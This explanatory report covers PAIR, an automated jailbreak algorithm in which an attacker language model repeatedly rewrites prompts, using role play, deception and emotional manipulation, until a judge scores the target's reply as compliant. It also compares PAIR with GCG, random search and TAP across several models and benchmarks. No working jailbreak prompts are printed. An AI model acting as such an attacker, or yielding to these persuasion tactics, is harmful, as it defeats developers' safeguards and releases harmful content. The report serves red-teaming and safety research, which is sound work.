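# PAIR: the Penn method that uses one language model to find jailbreaks in another

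## Jailbreaks in 2023 and the Penn group that wrote PAIR

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, is an algorithm that uses one large language model to find prompts that get past the safety training of another. An attacker model writes a prompt and sends it to the target model. A judge, which can be a third model, scores the reply. If the target refused, the attacker model receives the reply and the score and tries again. Chao, Robey and four colleagues, all at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the method in October 2023 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Its main selling point was that it often needed fewer than twenty queries (prompts sent to the target), while the automatic method they compared it with used about 256,000.

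### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. That writing includes malware, hate speech and false information, all of which the model can reproduce. Developers then train the model further, using human preferences between answers and sometimes feedback from other models, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers call this "aligning" the model, though the word also has much broader uses. This report uses it in the same narrow sense as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), to mean keeping a model from generating harmful content.

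After this training, a public chatbot will usually refuse an obviously harmful request. But the training does not delete what the model learned earlier, and a different wording can still bring it out. An input that does this is called a jailbreak. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined the term more exactly in *Jailbroken*. An attacker starts with a prompt P for something the developers trained the model to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the reply answers P. The researchers did not grade replies for accuracy, so confident but useless instructions would count as a success, which matters when reading success rates in this field.

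Wei and colleagues also proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third, for example by asking for role play. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a far narrower range of text than the original training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse one in that form.

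They tested both ideas by building attacks from them and running the attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts in a set taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, the kind of prompt the companies had trained against. One group of attacks made the model open its answer with an agreeable phrase. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure to continue in the same vein had produced them.

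Researchers still use the two explanations, though as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the prominent account of a problem that is still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that fail individually can work in combination.

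### Why researchers go looking for jailbreaks

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The practice goes back to US military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red teaming for AI as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, a definition that *STAR* (2024) uses.

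The main reason to search for jailbreaks is that other people will search for them anyway. Users were sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media from its first release. Years earlier, Microsoft had taken down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. A developer who finds such a failure first can train the model against it, or at least delay the model's release.

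Developers can also use red teaming to measure how well models resist attacks. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with 38,961 attacks and compared models of three sizes. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. Wei and colleagues were less hopeful about size, arguing that a bigger model would still have competing objectives and might gain new abilities faster than its safety training could cover them.

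An obvious objection to publishing an attack is that others can use it. Wei and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic and left the strongest prompts out of the paper. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but they also released their code.

An attacker needs a way to tell whether an attack has worked. Chao and colleagues define the task as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply to P and the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful requests for which the judge returns 1. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) listed several kinds of judge already in use: a check for a particular phrase, a second language model, human labelling and purpose-built classifiers. These can disagree, so success rates from different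 judges are hard to compare.

### Handwritten prompts and optimised suffixes

By autumn 2023 researchers distinguished two kinds of jailbreak. Prompt-level jailbreaks use ordinary, meaningful language. A person invents a scenario or pretext, tries it, and rewrites it if the model refuses. These prompts are readable and often work on more than one model, but writing one takes imagination and time. Human testers also have to read a lot of toxic text, which Chao and colleagues count as a drawback.

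Token-level jailbreaks come from a numerical search over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. The leading example was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues released in July 2023. GCG leaves the harmful request alone and appends a short suffix, twenty tokens long in their standard experiments. The search tries to make the model's reply begin with agreement. In symbols, it minimises the loss

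L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix),

on the theory that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on. Wei and colleagues had exploited the same tendency by hand.

Testing every possible token in every position would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to estimate roughly how the loss would change if one token replaced another. At each of 500 steps, the algorithm shortlists promising swaps for every position, draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish to a human reader.

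That default run uses 512 × 500 = 256,000 queries for a single harmful request. Chao and colleagues timed it at about 150 minutes on average on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is a lot of computation for one prompt. Each query is one pass through a model running on the attacker's own hardware, not a message sent to a chatbot, and the total is a fixed budget rather than the number of tries before the first success.

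GCG also needs white-box access, meaning the attacker must have the model's weights to compute gradients. Weights were available for open models such as Vicuna and Llama-2. Attacking one request at a time, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours with Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. It could not run on GPT-4 or Claude because outsiders had only black-box access to those models, which let them send prompts and read replies.

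Zou and colleagues got around the need for white-box access through transfer, which means finding a prompt by attacking one model and reusing it on another. They optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests, counting a request as jailbroken if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The need for white-box access was therefore less of a barrier than it sounds, at least that summer. But if a transferred suffix failed on a closed model, the search could not adapt it to that model without its gradients.

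This left a fairly clear gap for a method that could write readable prompts automatically, with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

### Earlier work on models that write prompts

The idea of using one language model to attack another was already a year and a half old. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had complained that human testers were expensive and thought of too few kinds of failure. In their system, built mostly at DeepMind, one model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The question-writer and the chatbot both used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model.

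From a one-line prompt, the first model produced half a million questions, and more than 18,000 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for drawing such replies. In the most aggressive setting, this raised the rate above 40%, but the model kept repeating one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off between hard tests and varied ones, and also that the classifier's mistakes could hide whole types of failure.

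They wanted any natural question that made the chatbot misbehave, whereas PAIR starts from one specific harmful request and revises the wording until the target complies. Chao and colleagues cite the 2022 work as an attempt at automation but criticize it for needing prompt engineering, the careful design of instructions for a model. That criticism is slightly odd, because PAIR itself depends heavily on a long, carefully written set of instructions to the attacker model.

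PAIR more closely resembles Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) to improve instructions for everyday language tasks, not to test safety. APE gives a language model a few examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the model proposes instructions that might produce those outputs. APE then tries each instruction on the model that will have to follow it, scores the results and discards the weak candidates. It needs only black-box access to the models. On 24 test tasks, the instructions it chose did as well as human-written ones or better.

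An iterative version of APE repeatedly has the model write variations on the best instructions so far, then scores them. Chao and colleagues call this version "similar to PAIR", but note that PAIR gives its model far more guidance and more examples, all specific to jailbreaking, and puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit in repeating the process. The top instruction tended to stay the same from round to round, and they left iteration off by default. It was therefore far from obvious in 2023 that repeated refinement would be worthwhile in jailbreaking.

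### The six authors and the ASSET Center

PAIR's six authors came from statistics, engineering and computer science. Patrick Chao was a doctoral student in statistics under Edgar Dobriban, who was also an author. Alexander Robey was a doctoral student in electrical and systems engineering under Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. Hassani had become an associate professor in that department in July 2023, with secondary posts in computer science and statistics, and had earlier published on optimisation and coding theory. Pappas chaired the department, and the GRASP Lab, Penn's robotics laboratory, lists him among its machine learning faculty. Robey, Hassani and Pappas later applied the method to robots in RoboPAIR.

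Eric Wong, the sixth author, was an assistant professor of computer science whose group works on debugging machine learning. His doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Zico Kolter, who co-invented the rival attack GCG and later sat on Robey's dissertation committee.

Wong's University of Pennsylvania page also describes him as part of the ASSET Center (AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy). Penn's engineering school set up the centre in the summer of 2022 under the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, to bring together people in fields such as machine learning, programming languages and robotics. Its first area of application was medicine, according to its *About ASSET* page. By November 2023 it had more than 40 faculty and 50 students, according to *Penn Engineering’s ASSET Center*, a news article for the school by Melissa Pappas (2023).

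PAIR's formal connection to the centre is through Robey, whom the paper's acknowledgements credit with an "ASSET AWS Trustworthy AI Fellowship". Amazon Web Services funded the fellowship, giving $700,000 in May 2023 to support ten doctoral students working under ASSET's auspices. Fischler (2023), in *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students*, described Robey's research at the time as deep learning that copes with changes in lighting, background and weather, and did not mention jailbreaks. The acknowledgements also list the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation as supporters of various authors, and the title page gives only the university as an affiliation. ASSET supported one of the authors and counted another as a member, but that is not enough to call PAIR an ASSET project.

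Four of the six, Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas, had submitted a defence called SmoothLLM days earlier, on 5 October 2023. They had noticed that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could push the attack success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of an incoming prompt, alters random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority.

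Typos are less likely to disrupt a prompt written in plain language. In an article on the ASSET Center's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper* page, Robey remarked that a 200-character prompt keeps its meaning for a human reader after ten characters change. He meant this in the defence's favour, since honest users would still get their answers, but it also applies to jailbreaks in ordinary English. Robey named such social-engineering attacks as a notable concern, and Chao and colleagues expected them to be harder to prevent than token-level attacks. However, a later revision of the SmoothLLM paper reports some success against PAIR.

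## October 2023: the algorithm and its first results

For each harmful request, PAIR searches for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P).

The second condition means that the reply R is a random draw from the target model's distribution of possible replies to P, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero in their experiments, which removed most of this randomness. They left the attacker's at one, so nearly all the variety in a run came from the attacker.

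### The loop

A run starts with one harmful request, which Chao and colleagues call the objective. In each round, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge scores the prompt and reply together. If the score is too low, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score, then tries again.

The attacker's conversation grows with every round. By the third attempt, it contains the first two prompts with their replies and scores. The attacker's weights never change, so any learning happens "in context", meaning the model adapts to its input. The target receives only the current prompt, plus its system prompt if it has one. A successful prompt is therefore a single self-contained message, which a tester can save and try on other models. Chao and colleagues left multi-turn attacks on the target for future work.

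Suppose the target normally refuses a certain request. In the first round it refuses, and the judge scores the reply 1. The attacker model writes a short note on what went wrong, perhaps that the purpose was too obvious, and then a prompt with a different pretext. This time the target gives a vague, partial answer, which the judge scores 4. The attacker might then note that the pretext worked but the answer lacked detail. Its third prompt keeps the pretext and asks for more detail. The target answers in full, the judge scores the reply 10, and the run stops after three queries. If the third reply had scored 6, the stream would have ended in failure, because partial compliance doesn't count as success.

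### Design choices

PAIR depends heavily on the attacker's system prompt. The prompt casts the model as a red-teaming assistant, states the objective, sets the output format, and gives several examples of good attempts along with replies the target might produce. It also recommends social engineering tactics such as role play, deception and emotional manipulation. The idea was to have a language model do the persuading in place of a human.

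Each output from the attacker has two labelled parts, an "improvement" note and a new prompt. The fixed format lets ordinary software extract the prompt and send only that to the target. The note comes first, so the attacker's analysis of the last failure is in its context when it writes the next prompt. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before an answer. Chao and colleagues also present the notes as a way for people to understand the attacker's approach, although a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the prompt.

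A single conversation can get stuck on a bad idea, so PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with its own history and a maximum of K attempts. The run ends at the first success and uses at most N × K queries to the target model. That limit doesn't include the attacker model's generation and the judge call that each query also requires.

For a fixed maximum number of queries, increasing the number of streams, N, means reducing the depth of each, K. More streams give more fresh starts, while more depth gives the attacker more chances to learn from a refusal. Chao and colleagues settled on N = 20 and K = 3, for a maximum of 60 queries. This is a fairly shallow search, since the attacker can revise each of its 20 first attempts at most twice.

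### Results on seven models

The test requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. AdvBench is repetitive (24 of the 520 are for bomb-building instructions), so Chao and colleagues picked 50 that covered its range with fewer duplicates. The attacker was Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built on Llama-2. The judge, GPT-4, scored replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak.

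| Target model | PAIR success | Average queries when PAIR succeeded | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 11.9 | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10% | 33.8 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | needs white-box access |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | needs white-box access |
| Claude Instant 1 | 6% | 28.0 | needs white-box access |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 17.7 | needs white-box access |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | needs white-box access |

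These figures are from the first version of the paper. A 2024 revision used a different judge, and developers have since replaced all seven models. With 50 requests, each success adds two percentage points, so the 6% for each Claude model means PAIR succeeded on three requests.

PAIR's strongest result in 2023 was on the closed models, which GCG could not attack directly. PAIR jailbroke three of the five on most requests with only ordinary access. Its perfect score on Vicuna is less impressive than it looks, because GCG scored nearly as high and Vicuna was both the attacker and the target.

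On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on more than five times as many requests as PAIR. Chao and colleagues suggest that Meta's extensive safety training had prepared Llama-2 for prompt-level attacks in particular, and they take PAIR's low score as evidence that the training worked. That seems plausible, but it also means that a low PAIR score could not show that a model was hard to jailbreak in general, since GCG's gibberish suffixes worked on Llama-2 about half the time.

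The rule was strict, since only a score of 10 counted as a success. But the target's replies stopped at 150 tokens, a little over 100 words, so the judge scored only the opening of an answer, and the score didn't show whether the rest would have been useful. In one of the seven tests, GPT-4 also graded its own replies.

The "twenty queries" in the title refers to averages that cover only successful runs, and a failed run used all 60 queries. Counting failures, PAIR used about 33 queries per request on GPT-4, or 53 per jailbreak found, and more than 950 per jailbreak on Claude 2. An average below 20 also implies that the count stopped at the first success and did not include a full opening round from all twenty streams.

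PAIR still used far fewer queries than GCG, about 21,000 times fewer on Vicuna. The gap in running time was much smaller. PAIR took about five minutes on average, which made it roughly 30 times faster. GCG runs its queries in bulk on the attacker's own hardware, so running time is probably the fairer comparison for someone who has that hardware. The query count matters more to someone paying to send prompts to a closed model.

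### Transfer to other models

Chao and colleagues then took the prompts that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. They used the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna, and the GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna.

| New target | PAIR prompts found on GPT-4 | PAIR prompts found on Vicuna | GCG prompts found on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | (original target) | (original target) |
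| Llama-2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | (original target) | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PaLM-2 | 27% | 18% | 6% |

The prompts found on GPT-4 transferred far better than those found on Vicuna, likely because GPT-4's stronger safety training filtered out weaker prompts. Vicuna complied with almost any prompt, so success on it was little evidence that a prompt would work on other models.

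Chao and colleagues write that PAIR's Vicuna prompts transferred more readily than GCG's "on all models", but their results do not quite support this. Both methods scored zero on Llama-2 and the two Claude models, and the difference on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was two percentage points, or about one prompt. PAIR had a substantial lead only on PaLM-2.

The comparison also put GCG at a disadvantage, because Chao and colleagues optimised only one suffix per request, on one model. Zou and colleagues had tried several suffixes on each request when they got much higher transfer rates that summer. Chao and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between PAIR and GCG. Prompts in ordinary language may exploit weaknesses that models share because they all learned from similar text, and companies may have patched their models against GCG after its release. If the patches had much effect, the results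 depended on how recently each attack had become public as well as on how effective it was.

### Changing the attacker and its instructions

The researchers ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of PAIR to find out how much it contributed. The first set used PaLM-2 as the target and all 50 requests. Replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5 as the attacker lowered the success rate from 72% to 58%, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher on standard benchmarks. Chao and colleagues suggested three possible explanations: Vicuna had fewer safeguards and may have been more willing to use unethical tactics, it may have followed the system prompt more faithfully, and an open model's output is easier to force into the required format.

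Later evidence suggests that general ability does help if the attacker doesn't refuse the task. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, ran PAIR against Llama-3-8B with two attackers that had no moderation. It succeeded on 20% of requests with Vicuna and on 66% with Mixtral, a much stronger open model. A PAIR score therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, and a target can look safer because the tester chose a weak attacker.

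Two other ablations removed parts of the attacker's instructions. Without the examples in the system prompt, PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests, but it needed an average of 21.3 queries instead of 14.6, and its prompts were blunter and less inventive. Omitting the examples also shortens the system prompt, which frees computation for more streams. Without the improvement note, the success rate fell to 56%. Chao and colleagues concluded that the written reasoning made the attacker's search more effective. The result is suggestive but weak evidence, because the drop was only eight requests out of 50 in one comparison.

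### Refinement or repeated sampling

The last ablation tested the iterative refinement that PAIR is named for. Chao and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 on thirty requests, with Vicuna as the attacker, and varied the maximum depth from one to eight. Attacks were most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a stream. A depth of two was the most efficient, with diminishing returns after that. Results got worse at depths beyond 50, possibly because the attacker had started repeating itself.

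A success on the first query involves no refinement. It comes from the system prompt and chance, and PAIR makes twenty first attempts. Repeated sampling can be effective even without feedback. If only 2% of first attempts at some request would succeed, 60 independent first attempts would still produce at least one jailbreak about 70% of the time.

A little algebra shows what refinement has to do to earn its place. For a given request, let p_k be the chance that the k-th attempt in a stream succeeds after the earlier ones have failed. The chance that a full PAIR run fails is

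[(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_K)]^N,

while the chance that the same number of fresh first attempts all fail is

(1 − p_1)^(N × K).

If every p_k equals p_1, the two expressions are equal and the feedback has not improved the odds of success. Refinement helps only if later attempts are, on the whole, more likely to succeed than a fresh start.

The depth experiment seems to show that this holds for the second attempt but not for later ones, though the success rates at different depths are not directly comparable. A stream gets to its fifth attempt only if the first four failed, so later attempts are mostly on harder requests. Some decline would appear even if the feedback were useful. A better test would compare 60 first attempts per request with 20 streams of three attempts each.

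Later results are consistent with the 2023 experiment. Sabbaghi and colleagues, who included Hassani and Pappas from the original PAIR team, ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B. It found only two more jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its successes. They attribute this to the attacker, which tends to drift from the original request after a few refusals and write prompts that the target will accept because they no longer ask for the harmful thing.

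Sabbaghi and colleagues' own method made 37% of its successes after the third round. It ranks prompts by how likely the target is to begin its reply with agreement, which can increase even while the target is still refusing. So extra rounds can help if the attacker gets a more informative signal. In hard cases, PAIR's attacker often gets just another refusal and another low score. But the more informative signal requires the target's token probabilities, and for most closed models Sabbaghi and colleagues had to compute it on open substitutes.

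The pattern seems to have lasted. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran PAIR against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using eight streams of up to twelve rounds. The study's adaptive attacks, including PAIR, tended to succeed within the first one or two refinement steps or not at all.

One revision probably helps, and the improvement note may help too. But a good share of PAIR's early success probably came from a well-written system prompt and twenty fresh starts. Zhou and colleagues had found something similar with APE, where repeating the process added little. This also makes comparisons between attacks harder to interpret. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that do unfold over several turns, warns that a higher success rate may reflect "simply a larger search budget" and not a better method. The same caution applies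 to comparisons between PAIR and its rivals whenever their query limits differ.

### Early reception and publication

Chao and colleagues presented PAIR at a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop, R0-FoMo, was about how robust large general-purpose models are when they work from few or no examples.

VentureBeat covered PAIR on 7 November 2023 and described the loop accurately, but it got several other things wrong. It wrote in its first sentence that PAIR could "automatically stop safety loopholes", but PAIR only finds them. It also wrote that PAIR was "unable to jailbreak" the Claude models. That was true of the transferred prompts, but direct attacks had worked on three of 50 requests for each model. The mistake is understandable, because the paper's transfer section has a sentence about being unable to jailbreak Claude "in all of the settings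 we considered". VentureBeat also reported that the Vicuna prompts had transferred to all the other models, but they had failed completely on three of the six.

WIRED's article of 5 December 2023, *A New Trick Uses AI to Jailbreak AI Models*, was mainly about a competing method from the security startup Robust Intelligence and researchers at Yale, though it is sometimes listed as coverage of PAIR, including on Robey's website. It gives the Penn work one sentence, calling it "a similar method" from a group led by Eric Wong without using the name PAIR. The next sentence credits the newer method with finding jailbreaks in half as many tries, so WIRED was already using PAIR as a baseline two months after its release. Penn and Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, later collaborated on the 2025 paper by Sabbaghi and colleagues.

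The paper was formally published sixteen months later at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which ran in Copenhagen from 9 to 11 April 2025, according to dblp's bibliography of the conference. Robey gave a talk there on the first day.

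## 2024 and 2025: re-tests, other judges and rival attacks

Chao and colleagues rewrote much of the PAIR paper in July 2024. They doubled the number of harmful requests to 100 and replaced Vicuna as the attacker with the stronger Mixtral. They raised the limit to 30 streams of three attempts each, or 90 queries per request. They also replaced GPT-4 as the judge with Llama Guard, a small open model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

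The new requests came from *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024). All six PAIR authors worked on it, along with researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI. Its 100 requests cover ten categories, such as malware, fraud and disinformation. Eighteen come from AdvBench, 27 come from other existing sets, and 55 are original.

PAIR succeeded on 88% of these requests with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but on 4% with Llama-2, 3% with Claude Instant 1 and none with Claude 2. Its success rate was lower than in October 2023 for every model that appears in both versions of the paper, even though PAIR now had a stronger attacker model and 50% more queries.

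Harder requests are one likely reason. When the JailbreakBench team ran PAIR on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 83% of the 18 AdvBench requests but only 58% of the new ones. However, 18 requests is a small sample, and there was no such gap on GPT-4.

Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), put PAIR's average time to a jailbreak at 34 seconds and its cost at about three cents in model access fees.

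### Choosing a judge

To pick a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, took the majority vote as the correct answer, and compared six automatic judges with it. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time and Llama Guard 76%. They chose Llama Guard anyway because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless pairs, against 16% for GPT-4, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A classifier built on BERT, an older language model, had a false-positive rate of 4%, although the paper's text suggests that Llama Guard's was the lowest. The BERT classifier missed even more jailbreaks than Llama Guard.

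Tolerating so many misses makes sense because the judge also determines when PAIR stops. If it misses a jailbreak, the search usually continues and may find another, so the main drawback is extra queries. If it mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak, the run ends and counts as a success. The chance of such a mistake grows with every attempt. At a 7% error rate, ten independent harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The real risk is probably lower, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise.

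This also explains how PAIR could score 88% on Vicuna with a judge that misses almost half of all jailbreaks. With only one reply per request, that judge would have flagged about 53% of the replies even if all of them had been jailbreaks.

### Queries per success

Like the 2023 averages, the revision's "queries per success" leaves out failed runs. For GPT-4 the figure is 23.7, but 52 of the 100 runs failed after using all 90 queries. With those included, the cost of one jailbreak is

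q + B(1 − s)/s,

where q is the reported queries per success, B is the query limit and s is the success rate. For GPT-4 this comes to 23.7 + 90 × 0.52/0.48, or about 121 queries. For Vicuna, with a reported figure of 10.0, it is about 22. For Claude Instant 1, the failures alone add 2,910 queries per jailbreak.

The query count for a successful run also depends on whether researchers stop counting at the first jailbreak. One PAIR record in the JailbreakBench archive lists 30 queries in total but only five up to the first jailbreak. The streams run in parallel, so the other 25 prompts in that round were still sent.

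### Disagreements between the two versions

The 2024 revision gives different results for which parts of PAIR matter most. In 2023, removing the attacker's written "improvement" note lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, and removing the examples from its instructions lowered it by two. In 2024, the drops were six points for the note and 17 for the examples. The two experiments used different attackers, targets, judges and requests, so both results could be right for their own set-ups. For example, the note might help Mixtral less than it helped Vicuna.

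The six-point effect is shaky in any case. PAIR scored 93% in the ablation with nothing removed, but 88% in the main experiment with the same attacker and target. Its score without the note was 87%, almost identical to the main result, so the revision offers little evidence that the written reasoning helps. The evidence that the examples help is stronger, since PAIR scored 76% without them, well below both 88% and 93%.

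Chao and colleagues also wrote three versions of the attacker's instructions, each using a different style of persuasion. The role-play version alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. The other two added little, though the result might differ for a model better trained against role play.

An appendix reprints the original AdvBench results with two unexplained changes. The PaLM-2 column is now labelled Gemini but still shows a 72% success rate and 14.6 queries. Two different models are very unlikely to match exactly, so this is probably a labelling mistake. GCG's query count has fallen from 256,000 to 5,120, while its success rates are unchanged. The new count reduces PAIR's query advantage on Vicuna from a factor of about 21,000 to about 430.

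### JailbreakBench and HarmBench

The JailbreakBench team compared PAIR with three other attacks, again with Mixtral as the attacker and a limit of 90 queries. They scored the replies with Llama-3-70B, a larger open model than Llama Guard.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG (transferred from Vicuna to the GPT models) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
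| One popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

PAIR came last on Vicuna, behind a template that was publicly available online. The template failed completely on the other three models, probably because developers had patched it, but PAIR still worked on both GPT models, which is the best argument for an attack that writes new prompts.

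The last row is more damaging to PAIR, which found no jailbreaks for Llama-2. Random search, which makes small changes to a suffix and keeps those that make an agreeable reply more likely, broke the model on 90% of requests. Random search had some advantages over PAIR, since it started from a hand-tuned template and used the target's token probabilities. Its query counts also leave out the work of preparing its starting point.

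Llama-3-70B was a better judge than Llama Guard in the team's own test. On 300 examples labeled by human experts, it agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 at 90.3%. Llama Guard agreed 72% of the time and missed 61% of the jailbreaks.

PAIR scored higher than in the July revision on GPT-3.5 but lower on Vicuna and GPT-4, even though a judge that misses fewer jailbreaks should raise success rates. One possible reason for the lower scores is that JailbreakBench doesn't let attacks use its scoring judge during the search, so that they don't overfit to it. PAIR can therefore stop at a reply that its own judge accepts but Llama-3-70B later rejects. The averages of 34 queries on Vicuna and 51 on GPT-4 appear to include failed attempts, since Llama-2 has an average of 88 with no successes. If so, PAIR used about 49 queries per jailbreak on Vicuna and 150 on GPT-4.

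A second benchmark, *HarmBench*, had appeared in February 2024. It compared 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences, after finding that earlier papers had tested their attacks in ways that were hard to compare. PAIR was one of the 18, and HarmBench's open code gave later researchers a ready-made version of it to run. HarmBench also covers requests that JailbreakBench leaves out, including copyright violations and requests that come with an image or background text.

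HarmBench has its own judge, a version of Llama-2-13B trained for the purpose. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this judge as comparable to GPT-4 in its agreement with people. The JailbreakBench team found much lower agreement, 78.3%, largely because the judge flagged many harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Both results could be right, because a judge's accuracy depends on the replies it grades. By 2026 some testers had moved from a single judge to a panel of five.

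### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR's closest rival is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, which WIRED had covered in December 2023. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built it directly on PAIR after noticing two weaknesses. PAIR's streams all begin from the same instructions, so many of their opening prompts use nearly the same strategy. The attacker also often drifts off topic, as Sabbaghi and colleagues later found too. After one off-topic prompt, its next is more likely to be off topic as well.

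TAP replaces the separate streams with a tree. In each round:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards the ones that no longer ask for the original information, before they reach the target.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts another round, up to a maximum of ten.

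PAIR is the special case of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) with one variation per round and no discarding. Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the 50 AdvBench requests from the original PAIR paper, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They later extended the comparison to models released in 2024.

| Target | TAP success | TAP average queries | PAIR success | PAIR average queries |
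|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

These averages include failed runs, so they are not comparable with those in the PAIR paper. The PAIR columns are also a useful replication by a separate group, which measured 60% on GPT-4, close to the 62% the PAIR paper reported in 2023.

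TAP beat PAIR on every model, usually with fewer queries. It was allowed up to 400 queries per request, against PAIR's 60, and on Claude 3 Opus it used about twice as many as PAIR. The query counts also leave out the evaluator's work on prompts that never reached the target. But the higher limit can't explain the result on GPT-4o, where TAP found more jailbreaks with 60% fewer queries. When the researchers graded the GPT-4o replies by hand without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead grew to 88% against 62%.

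Most of TAP's improvement over PAIR seems to come from branching. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP without branching succeeded on 48% of requests, barely more than PAIR. TAP without the off-topic check still reached 72%, but it needed 55.4 queries instead of 22.5.

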